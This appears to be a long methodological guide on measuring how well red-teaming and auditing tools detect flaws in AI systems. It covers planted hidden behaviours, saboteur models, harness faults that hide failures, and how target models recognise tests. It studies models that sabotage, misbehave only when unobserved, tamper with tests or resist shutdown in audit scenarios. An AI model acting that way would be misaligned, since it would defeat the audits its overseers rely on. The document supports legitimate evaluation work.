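Two of Anthropic's own tests have given mixed results. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its red-teaming agent had found 7 of 10 behaviours implanted in test models. This is the same 70% as in the assistant example, but with only ten behaviours the interval is even wider, at about 40% to 89%. In the saboteur experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, the tool's report exposed the one model trained to do as much damage as possible but missed both models trained on examples of subtler sabotage. The tool's detection rate in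 that experiment therefore depended on how blatant the sabotage was.

A planted behaviour may also fail to take hold. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used seven of the smaller models released with AuditBench, selected by how clearly each showed its planted behaviour. If two of the 20 flaws in the assistant had not taken hold, the tool could have found at most 18, and its 14 finds would have meant a detection rate of 78%. It is better to check this before the run, because an auditor who checks afterwards will be tempted to excuse awkward misses as flaws that never took hold.

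Kane and colleagues also planted some flaws that were very hard to find. They trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions suggested that nobody would review the answers, and five matching models to always behave well. They then tried ten known methods of drawing out hidden behaviour, collecting 100 answers from each model with each method. The bad behaviour appeared about as often in the clean models as in the flawed ones. Without the clean models for comparison, some of the bad answers could easily have been mistaken for successful finds.

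A small amount of extra training did separate the pairs. Kane and colleagues trained each model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small share of its parameters change, typically 3% to 10%. Models that already had the behaviour picked it up faster. The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour, but does need a good guess about what the behaviour is and permission to train the model. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

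### Making plants that resemble real flaws

Nobody knows how hard the undiscovered flaws in a real model are to find, so an auditor can't plant flaws of matching difficulty. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that the flaws in their own models may be easier to find than real ones, because narrow training leaves traces that a problem with more diffuse origins might not. They recommend testing tools on models made in many different ways. An auditor who has only one way of planting flaws should treat the resulting detection rate as applying only to that kind of flaw.

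Putting back flaws that people once found in the real system is probably the best starting point. More than half of the vulnerabilities in Lipp and colleagues' study were old ones that other researchers had reinserted into newer versions of the same programs. The analysers did no better or worse on those programs than on programs with their original vulnerabilities, which suggests that reinserted flaws are a reasonable substitute. For an assistant, the auditor could restore an old set of instructions or switch off a fix that the developer made after a complaint. These flaws have their own bias, though, because they include only those that somebody managed to find.

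It also helps to rate each flaw's difficulty before running the tool, as NIST did. The auditor can then give separate miss rates for easy and hard flaws, and a reader who thinks most real flaws are hard can ignore the rate for easy ones. The difficulty ratings will be partly subjective, so two people should make them independently.

Each flawed copy should have a harmless twin that is as similar as possible. If the flawed assistant reveals order histories to anyone with a customer's name, the twin might reveal them only after a proper identity check. A tool that flags both is reacting to the discussion of orders rather than to the missing check. NIST gave full credit for a find only if the tool didn't also flag the corrected code. On average, this rule cut the tools' scores by 36% on Wireshark's existing bugs but by only 7% on the planted bugs.

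Using a separate copy for each flaw also keeps the flaws from interfering with one another. When NIST planted 30 bugs in the database program SQLite, some interfered with others, so its researchers had to rerun the proof for every bug each time they added one. Similarly, if one planted flaw makes an assistant refuse all questions about accounts, the tool will never reach a second flaw that makes it leak account numbers. Even after this checking, ten of the 30 SQLite bugs turned out to be of a different type from the one intended.

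Finally, the person who plants the flaws should not be the person who runs the tool. When Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it, a strict information barrier separated the people who trained the model from the teams. An auditor working alone could ask a colleague at another firm to plant the flaws. The tool's maker shouldn't see the flaws either, at least not until the auditor has finished using them.

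### Fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and human testers

Planted flaws also allow a fair comparison between ways of attacking. A fixed list of attacks gives the same test every time, so it is good for checking whether an old flaw has come back. But it can't follow up on a suspicious answer, and it finds only the flaws its author thought of. Kane and colleagues give the example of a natural flaw in Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of running any. They saw no sign of this with their own test prompts, but other researchers had already used a large automated search, which evolved its prompts as it ran, to find prompts that trigger it.

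More freedom to adapt doesn't help with every flaw, however. In *AuditBench*, an agent that could simply chat with the target identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. When the agent could also read transcripts from the first version of Petri, it succeeded in only 30.9%. Petri adapts within each conversation, but it had started those conversations from 106 standard scenarios, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. The two approaches were good at different things:

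| Planted behaviour | Agent that only chatted | Agent that also had Petri's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 attempts | 41 of 64 |
| Withholds information to protect animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |

Extra information made the agent worse at finding the second behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that after reading Petri's summaries, agents questioned the target only about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. For another behaviour, in which the model grows more enthusiastic during a conversation, the summaries described the problem directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery. A detection rate therefore depends on both the tool and whoever reads its output. An auditor who plans to have a junior colleague read the transcripts should also have one read them in the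 test.

There is less evidence on how human testers compare with automated tools. Three of the four teams in Anthropic's game found the hidden objective, but they could examine the model's training data and internal workings, which most auditors can't. The human auditor in the saboteur experiment relied on transcripts that the tool had produced. He put the probability that a model was sabotaging Anthropic above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. He also missed some incriminating evidence in the transcripts. Neither experiment had people and a tool look for the same flaws separately.

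Older work on ordinary software compared manual and automated methods. Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi describe a study of three electronic health record systems in which systematic manual attacks found the most design flaws, static analysis found the most code flaws, and automated attacks found the most flaws per hour. AI systems may well be similar, with tools covering more ground and people better at noticing that a system's rules make no sense. But the researchers could not count the flaws that every method missed, because nobody knew how many flaws the three systems contained.

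An auditor who plants flaws can count how many of them human testers find. The testers can attack the same 20 copies of the assistant as the tool, with the same written definition of a find and a fixed number of hours, before they see any of the tool's results. The main difficulty is that people remember what they found. Sheshadri and colleagues could send their agent to each model 16 times with no memory of earlier visits, but a person who has learned where the flaws are can no longer fairly test how hard they are to find. The auditor will need new testers or new flaws for every repetition, which makes human detection rates expensive to measure and is probably one reason so few exist.

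## Checking the test harness and whether the model recognises the test

In the example, the tool missed six of the 20 planted flaws. Its attack generator may never have written the right attacks, or it may have written them and the harness ran the test incorrectly. A harness can send the wrong system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), cut a reply short, or record a lost connection as a safe answer. The scorer may then correctly label a response that reveals nothing about the system.

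The auditor already has an input that triggers each of the 20 flaws by hand. A quick check is to send each input through the tool's harness and scorer several times, since replies vary. The tool should report a failure for all 20. If it never reports a failure for one of them, the fault is in the harness or the scorer. The table lists common harness faults and a check for each.

| Fault | Effect on the results | Check |
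|---|---|---|
| Wrong system prompt or missing text | The model answers a different question, or follows different rules | Read the exact request that reached the model |
| Cut-off reply | The scorer never sees the harmful part | Count replies that hit the length limit, and rerun them with a higher one |
| Broken simulated tool | An attack that needs the tool fails even on a vulnerable system | Call each tool by hand and look at what it changed |
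| Timeout scored as a refusal | Crashes look like successful defences | Compare the number of attacks sent with the number of usable replies |
| Target set up differently from the product | The results describe another system | Compare the settings, and rerun a sample on the product itself |

### Errors that look like safety

Karuppiah (2025), in *Validity of Scan Reports Despite Logged Errors*, asked Microsoft's support forum whether a red-teaming report was valid if the logs contained errors. The report gave an attack success rate (ASR) of zero for every test, which would look like a perfect result to anyone who read only the success rates. A Microsoft moderator found "404" errors in the logs for every risk category, which meant that the prompts had never reached the model. The tool had scored empty or failed conversations, so the moderator advised treating the report as invalid.

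Tools differ in how they count errors and unusable replies. garak leaves outputs it can't score out of the rate and counts them separately, so a category in which the target never gave a usable reply can appear as 0 out of 0. Inspect, the framework on which Petri runs, stops at the first error by default and leaves errors out of the rate if the user lets the run continue. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* normally gives an empty reply a score of 0 and keeps it in the total. That makes sense in an exam, where a blank answer is wrong, but in a red-teaming test where 1 means that the attack succeeded, it would count an empty reply as a successful defence.

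According to Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks*, part of the documentation for a toolkit that tests AI agents, an attack counts as "errored" if the target crashes, nothing can score the result, or the attacking model declines to attack. The toolkit leaves errored attacks out of the ASR but always sets their "passed" field to true, so an auditor who counted passes would count these errors as successful defences.

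Blank verdicts from the scorer are equally easy to misread. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes tests that used reasoning models as safety scorers. These models work through a problem in hidden text before answering. With a limit of 16 tokens (fragments of words), they used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, with no error message, so a harness that treated a blank verdict as "safe" would have passed every attack. With 500 tokens, the models scored almost perfectly.

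An auditor should therefore account for every attack. Suppose a tool sends 1,000 attacks, of which 20 succeed and 60 time out. The attack success rate is 2.0% if the timeouts count as defences and 2.1% if they are excluded, but it could be as high as 8% if all the timed-out attacks would have succeeded. If that range is too wide to support the conclusion, the auditor needs to rerun those 60 attacks.

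Auditors also need to check what caused each apparent refusal. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle biosecurity tasks, separates refusals by the model itself from blocks by the model's provider, technical errors and empty runs. A provider's filter may protect customers, but an auditor who counts its blocks as the model's refusals will misjudge any product that runs the model without that filter.

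### Faults between the attack and the reply

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, identified 15 recurring faults across eight cybersecurity benchmarks. One benchmark's harness stopped each reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 put a line break in its reasoning before it reached an answer, so the harness recorded nothing. Letting the model finish and removing the reasoning before grading raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. In a red-teaming run, the same fault could make the harness record a harmful answer as blank.

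*TAF-MED* (2026), a study of conversations about self-treatment, has a useful routine for handling test harness errors. Before the analysis, the researchers checked for missing replies, incorrect conversation histories and replies from the wrong model. They kept cut-off replies in the main results, then repeated the analysis without them to see what changed.

A harness can also lose part of the prompt. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through software that divides up or repeats the model's work. One such program split each question among several "workers" and dropped the multiple-choice options. Option markers appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in no more than five inputs at any worker position. Measured safety fell by 7.3 percentage points overall. On questions about sycophancy, however, Claude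 Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher, so the direction of the error can depend on the model. An auditor might not notice the missing options in a transcript that records only the original question, so it is better to save the final request to each model.

Simulated tools can fail while appearing to work. MedAgentBench tests agents on a simulated health records system. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), when an agent tries to change a record, the harness returns the message that the request was "accepted and executed successfully" but changes nothing. The benchmark's makers documented this simplification, and it may be harmless for their purpose. But suppose an attacker plans to change a customer's email address and then have the assistant send a password reset to the new one. With a tool like this, the second step would fail even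 if the assistant were completely vulnerable.

Tests also go out of date. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a computer, and found that changes to websites had broken 13 of its 46 browser tasks, which understated agents' performance on the browser tasks by 28%. The same paper found tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing, because success meant leaving the environment unchanged.

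Reading raw transcripts is the best way to find faults nobody thought to look for. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined the transcripts of 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, and classified each as a real failure by the agent, a mistake by the scorer, a broken task or impossible to judge. An auditor can sort a sample of unsuccessful attacks in the same way, because only the attacks that the system really resisted are evidence of safety.

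### Testing the harness with known answers

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found a fault that arose from using a new harness with τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents that make changes to a database. τ-bench's scoring function works out the correct final state of the database by resetting it and carrying out the correct solution, but it doesn't then restore the database to the state the agent left it in. This causes no trouble in τ-bench's own runner, which never reads the database again. Chen's harness scored each conversation a second time after it ended, and so compared the correct solution with itself.

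Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database to correct the scores. Across 4,320 conversations, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place, with 98.0%, to third, with about 64%, while Qwen3.7-Plus took a narrow and statistically uncertain lead. An auditor who connects a borrowed tool to new code risks similar scoring errors, and the tool's maker can't test for them in advance.

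Simple controls would have exposed the fault. An agent that does nothing should fail, and the reference solution should pass. Chen also checks that scoring twice gives the same answer and that the order of scoring doesn't matter. To test these checks, Chen put deliberate faults into the scoring code. The checks caught 54 of the 57 combinations of fault and test system that behaved differently from the correct code. They missed one fault, which made the scorer hide its own errors, on each of three test systems. Because Chen wrote all the faults, this result doesn't show how many unknown faults the checks would find. The method also did not transfer to a second benchmark.

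A red-teaming auditor can connect the tool to three dummy targets before the real one:

- A target that always refuses should have an ASR of 0%.
- A target that returns a prepared harmful answer to every attack should have an ASR near 100%.
- A target that is switched off should produce an error, not a score.

The third would have caught the problem in Karuppiah's scan. garak also includes detectors that always pass or always fail a response, so an auditor can test the rest of the harness separately from the real scorers. For attacks that take several turns, a target that repeats something from an earlier message is worth adding, because Promptfoo's *Red Team Troubleshooting Guide* lists lost conversation context among its common problems.

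### Running the same tests in another harness

In January 2026, METR (2026) published the results of moving from Vivaria, a harness it had built itself, to Inspect. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. To isolate the effect of the move, it compared five models on the same tasks in both harnesses:

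| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon changed by the most minutes, but when METR compared scores task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 differed significantly between the harnesses. Both did better in Vivaria, probably because its prompts and other software suited them slightly better. On METR's newer set of tasks, three models each had almost the same time horizon in both harnesses. METR attributes most of the change in its published estimates, including a 55% rise for GPT-5, to the new tasks and to chance.

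This is fairly reassuring about two mature harnesses, and it shows how to compare them. An auditor should send the same saved attacks through both harnesses and compare the results attack by attack. A difference in the overall rate may be noise, and similar overall rates may hide differences that cancel out.

Differences are larger when the product includes software around the model. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI give a model instructions, tools and permission rules. On *HarnessSafe* (2026), which measures how well agents contain attacks that persist in this software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.4 in Claude Code and 62.3 in Codex CLI. *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that changing the agent software could change the same model's ASR more than fourfold, and *V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that the choice of software matters more for stronger models. A good result for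 the model alone, or for the model in another company's software, is therefore weak evidence about the product.

The auditor should test through the same route as customers, with the production system prompt, tools and filters, and have the company confirm these settings in writing. The auditor should also fix the model version and save the version name returned with each reply. Chen's provider did not guarantee that any version would stay the same, so Chen could replay old conversations but not generate them again. In that case, repeating a small set of attacks at the start and end of the audit may reveal a large change in the model, though not a subtle one.

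### How a model can recognise a test

Even when the harness works correctly, the results can mislead if the target recognises the test and behaves better than it would with a customer. Petri's auditor model invents the user, the tools and the tools' output, and invented details can look wrong. In one audit from *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), the target model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, wrote that a made-up file identifier looked like a "fake mocked value".

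Anthropic distinguishes signs of a test in the environment, such as an implausible user or inconsistent tool results, from signs in the task itself. An assistant that suddenly has unusual authority and a folder of secrets may suspect a test, no matter how realistic the folder looks. A tool's maker can remove the environmental clues, but often can't remove the temptation without defeating the purpose of the test.

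Tests from a widely shared tool are probably easier for models to recognise. Many users run the same seeds with the same few auditor models, which tend to reuse similar phrasing and plots. A later model whose training data includes published transcripts could learn this style without memorising any seeds. Private seeds help only partly, because the same auditor models still write the conversations. The size of this effect is unclear.

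For Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, Anthropic added a classifier that reads each of the auditor model's actions before the target sees it and requests a rewrite if it looks unrealistic. Anthropic also revised the seeds by hand, adding specific and varied names and places, removing language that implied nobody was watching, and moving temptations later in the conversation. On Claude models, the new seeds lowered the rate at which targets said they were being tested. The median reduction was 21.7% with the new seeds, 37.2% with the classifier, and 47.3% with both. Targets therefore still said they were being tested about half as often as before, and Anthropic had no concrete evidence about suspicion that they did not state.

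### The realism win rate and its limits

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses a measure that doesn't depend on what the target says. A judge model reads two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and decides which is more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit. If the judge compares an audit with 25 real sessions and picks the audit eight times, the win rate is 32%. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could do no better than guess.

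Kissane and colleagues ran five scenarios in which a coding assistant has to fix a bug without changing the tests, although one test is impossible to pass. They gave Petri's auditor model a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. Across 50 audits, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge flagged audits as "too clean" much less often, but flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor model had more detail to keep track of.

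There are several reasons not to read 32.8% as a general measure of Petri's realism:

- The real sessions came from the first author's own work with Claude Code, and were less dramatic than most audits. The judge could have done well just by picking the more dramatic transcript. When it compared real conversations with one another, it tended to rate the harmful ones as less realistic.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the auditor, the target and the judge.
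- The library helped much less when the scenario itself looked suspicious. In a test of whether a model would resist a shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero with the library alone. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library then raised it only to 19.3%.

More realistic audits also made no significant difference to how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the tests. The model may not have been adjusting its behaviour, or these audits may still have been too easy to recognise.

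### Putting the target in a real coding agent

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, went further by running the target inside Claude Code, Codex CLI or Google's Gemini CLI. Their program, DISH, intercepts the traffic between the agent software and the model. The target sees the software's real instructions, tool definitions and reminders, while Petri's auditor model still invents the user's messages and the tool results. Each target also acted as the judge:

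| Target and judge | Win rate with ordinary Petri | Win rate with DISH |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 3% |

Only the gains for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant, and DISH did not reduce the rate at which targets voiced suspicion. Stronger models are better at spotting audits. In a separate comparison, Ahlqvist and colleagues found that ordinary Petri audits had a win rate of 66% with the small Claude Haiku 4.5 as target and judge, but 3% with Claude Opus 4.7. An auditor who measures realism with a weaker judge may therefore overestimate it.

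Ahlqvist and colleagues also had a copy of the target criticise each of the auditor model's drafts and choose the most realistic version. This raised the win rate further, to 9% for GPT-5.5 when combined with DISH. However, it made the audits drift from their intended scenarios, and it lets the model under audit influence its own test. The researchers saw no sign of the copies colluding, but did not investigate the possibility.

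Lim and Neo's method is the most promising for outside auditors, because it needs only public data. They take a real coding session, cut it partway through, and let an auditor model continue it towards a test. In one scenario, a locked file stops the target from saving its work, and the audit tests whether it will override the lock. On 90 audits, the win rate was 42%, compared with 43% for the real sessions and 29% for Petri audits that built the same scenarios from scratch. Only five of 900 audits contained even a possible sign of suspicion. However, the judge read the real opening along with the invented continuation, which lasted at most three exchanges. A longer test would give the auditor model more chances to make a mistake.

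### When recognition can't be ruled out

None of these methods shows that a target mistakes the test for real use. The rate of voiced suspicion is a lower bound on how often the target recognises a test, because a model can suspect one without saying so. Ahlqvist and colleagues think the realism win rate is closer to an upper bound, since the judge knows that one transcript is a test and can compare it with a real one. An auditor should collect both measures, and shouldn't assume that a model is fooled because it voices no suspicion. When Ahlqvist and colleagues added the critic to DISH, Claude Opus 4.7's score for voiced suspicion fell from 0.31 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the model could still pick out most of the audits when asked.

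The most direct remedy is to compare the assistant's behaviour in the tests with its behaviour in real use. If the company agrees, the auditor can read a sample of customer conversations with private details removed. Rare failures may not appear in the sample, but a failure that is common there and never appeared in the tests would be a strong warning about the tests.

The auditor can also run the same scenarios in a more and a less realistic version. If the target behaves worse in the more realistic version, a clean result from the less realistic one deserves little weight. But the results may be harder to interpret. When the critic made Petri's audits more realistic, scores for concerning behaviour rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. Many of GPT-5.5's earlier failures were drastic acts, such as emailing a regulator, in contrived situations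 that the more realistic audits no longer produced. If the two versions give the same result, the target may have recognised both as tests.

Whether the model recognises the test matters less for flaws outside the model. If a bank's database returns any customer's record on request, the auditor can test the database directly. For flaws in the model's own behaviour, a detection rate measured on planted flaws may be too high, because most planted flaws stay active even when the model suspects a test. The auditor can plant a few that don't, for example by making an assistant leak records only when nothing in the conversation suggests a test. If the tool finds the ordinary flaws but misses these, a run that finds no flaws is poor evidence about a model that might behave differently when it suspects a test.

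## Why separately built tools can miss the same flaws

An auditor whose tool has missed six of 20 planted flaws may want to run a second tool. Suppose the second tool also misses 30% of flaws. If the misses are independent, meaning that knowing what one tool missed doesn't help predict what the other will miss, both tools would miss the same flaw only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), or for about two flaws in 20. A third such tool would reduce that to under 3%.

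Long before anyone red-teamed a language model, software engineers hoped that separately written programs would fail independently, but researchers who tested for this independence did not find it.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *N-version programming*, several people separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. The method relies on the programmers making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor.

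All the students worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson ran the 27 student programs on the same million random inputs and checked the results against another program that they had good reason to trust. Six of the student programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

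An auditor with two tools is more interested in pairs. The published counts give these averages:

| | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| One program | 702 |
| Two programs together, if failures were independent | 0.4 |
| Two programs together, as observed | 13 |

A second program helped a great deal, since a typical pair failed together far less often than one program failed alone. But joint failures were still about 36 times as common as they would have been if the programs had failed independently.

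Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Each shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

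### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment's problem was too small, its testing inadequate and its programming casual, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In one of their own experiments, they removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

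In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their critics had not tested for independence. Counting identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. Many of the faults behind the joint failures looked unrelated, and some were in different parts of the programs. An auditor who finds nothing in common between the code of two red-teaming tools likewise learns little about whether they miss the same flaws.

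The complaint that the programs were poor was weak, because the 27 programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in one of the UCLA experiments, though Knight and Leveson conceded that the UCLA inputs might have been chosen to be difficult. Experience didn't prevent shared faults either. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience produced faults that coincided with those of a student who had none.

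Knight and Leveson also pointed out that the critics' 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to write different programs. Their own specification was about six pages long and described only what the program should do.

A larger study later had the same result. NASA led a team from four universities that produced 20 programs, and according to Knight and Leveson, these did not fail independently either. Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics, both co-wrote the published paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991).

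It is still fair to object that the university experiments used students and small programs. Knight and Leveson themselves said their result might not extend to other applications. They rejected only the assumption that the versions fail independently, although people sometimes say they rejected the use of several versions.

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of a program, now that language models can write them cheaply. Versions written by one model may well share more mistakes than the 27 students' versions did. The same concern applies to red-teaming tools that use the same model to write their attacks.

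### Some flaws are hard for every tool

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains that programs can fail on the same inputs, even when their programmers have no contact, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. The model is about programs and inputs, but the same reasoning applies to tools and flaws.

Let θ be the difficulty of a flaw, meaning the share of all the tools people might build that would miss it. If two people build tools separately, the chance that both tools miss a particular flaw is θ × θ, or θ². The chance that both miss a randomly chosen flaw is the average of θ² over all flaws. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, which measures how much the values differ from one another:

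P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If two tools missed flaws independently, the chance that both miss a given flaw would be (E[θ])², the square of the average miss rate. The true chance is this figure plus the variance of θ across flaws, so it is at least as high, and the two are equal only if every flaw is equally hard to find.

Suppose each tool misses an easy flaw with probability 0.1 and a hard flaw with probability 0.5, and half the flaws are of each kind:

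| | Easy half | Hard half | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool misses the flaw | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Both tools miss the flaw | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

If two tools each miss 30% of flaws and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given flaw is 0.3² = 0.09. If some flaws are harder to find than others, so that each flaw's chance of being missed by either tool is 0.2 above or below the average, the variance of 0.2² = 0.04 raises the chance that both miss a flaw to 0.13. With 20 flaws, both tools would miss 2.6 on average instead of 1.8.

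A flaw the first tool missed is probably a hard one. In this example, five in six of the missed flaws are hard. The second tool therefore misses about 43% of the flaws the first one missed, even though it misses only 30% of flaws overall.

The joint miss rate can be much higher with the same average miss rate per tool. If tools of one kind can never find 30% of flaws and always find the rest, any two of them miss the same 30%, so the second tool adds nothing. An auditor who knows only that two tools of the same kind each miss 30% of flaws can't tell from the model whether they jointly miss 9%, 30% or something in between.

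Even very good tools can miss the same flaws. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small invented example in which a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If two such programs failed independently, they would fail together about 0.003% of the time, but in the example they fail together 0.37% of the time. Adding the second program prevents only about a third of the failures, because nearly all the failures come from a few inputs that most of the programs get wrong.

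The model is more useful for explaining joint misses than for predicting them. Measuring how hard a single flaw is to find would require many separately built tools. The formula also gives an average over all possible pairs of tools, and an auditor's own pair may do better or worse. For life-critical software, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence. An audit can tolerate far more failures than an aircraft can, but 20 planted flaws are still too few to reliably distinguish 1.8 joint misses from 2.6.

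The model also assumes that toolmakers choose their designs separately. But they can read the same papers and copy the same published jailbreaks, which could make the flaws their tools miss overlap more than variation in difficulty alone would.

Planted flaws may not reveal the problem, because the person who plants them can have the same blind spot as the toolmakers. Knight and Leveson describe a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. They suggest that people who write tests tend to make the same mistakes as people who write programs. If nobody thought of attacking an assistant through a calendar invitation, that attack could be missing from both tools and the auditor's 20 flaws, and the measured detection rates would then be too high.

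### Tools with different weaknesses

Two tools that work in different ways may find different flaws hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs whose authors deliberately use different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty for each flaw, θ_A and θ_B, and the formula becomes:

P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

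The last term, the covariance, is positive if flaws that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the two tools are less likely to miss the same flaw than they would be if their misses were independent.

In the table, the auditor's first tool misses 10% of one half of the flaws and 50% of the other half, as before. The rows compare four possible partners for it:

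| Second tool | Misses in the half that is easy for the first tool | Misses in the half that is hard for the first tool | Both tools miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same strengths | 10% | 50% | 13% |
| Equally good at both halves | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Opposite strengths | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Opposite strengths, but poor overall | 90% | 40% | 14.5% |

The tool with opposite strengths and the tool with the same strengths each miss 30% of flaws on their own, but adding the one with opposite strengths leaves fewer than half as many flaws that both tools in the pair miss. The last row shows that being different isn't enough. That tool is relatively better at the flaws the first one finds hard, but it misses so many overall that the auditor would do better with a second tool of the original kind.

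Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming negative covariance in a real project. In the data from the 27 programs, the correlation between the two universities' programs was positive. They still expect two different methods to do better on average than two uses of the same method, if the methods are equally good on their own. This holds when one success out of two is enough, as in an audit where either tool can report the flaw. It can fail when a majority has to agree, so an auditor who ignores flaws that only one of three tools reports might lose the benefit.

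Tools can also become more alike over time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make each program more reliable while making the programs less diverse. If two toolmakers both improve their tools on the same public set of flaws, each tool may find more flaws, but the flaws they still miss may become more similar.

### Thirteen fuzzers and five static analysers

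The best evidence on mixing methods comes from ordinary software. Unlike a static analyser, a *fuzzer* runs the program on large numbers of generated inputs and records those that make it go wrong. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (Hassler, Görz and Lipp, 2025) tested 13 fuzzers and five static analysers on 112 known vulnerabilities in seven open-source programs. Each fuzzer had ten 48-hour runs, and a vulnerability counted as found if any run triggered it.

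The 13 fuzzers found very similar sets of flaws. The best, AFL++, found 37, and the other 12 together added only six. All 13 found the same quarter of those 43 flaws. Hassler and colleagues point out that most modern fuzzers derive from one older program, AFL, so the 13 are much less varied than they seem.

The fuzzers also shared a setup. One vulnerability appears only on 32-bit computers, but the researchers had built every program for 64-bit ones, so no fuzzer could trigger it. Two red-teaming tools that reach an assistant through the same faulty harness would have a similar problem, even if their attacks were very different.

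The static analysers' finds varied more. CodeQL found 31 vulnerabilities and the other four analysers added nine. The results for the two groups were:

| | Analysers found it | Analysers missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers found it | 10 | 33 | 43 |
| Fuzzers missed it | 30 | 39 | 69 |
| Total | 40 | 72 | 112 |

If the two groups' misses had been independent, the groups would have missed about 44 of the same vulnerabilities (69 × 72 / 112). They shared 39 misses, slightly fewer, which fits the idea that different methods tend to miss different flaws.

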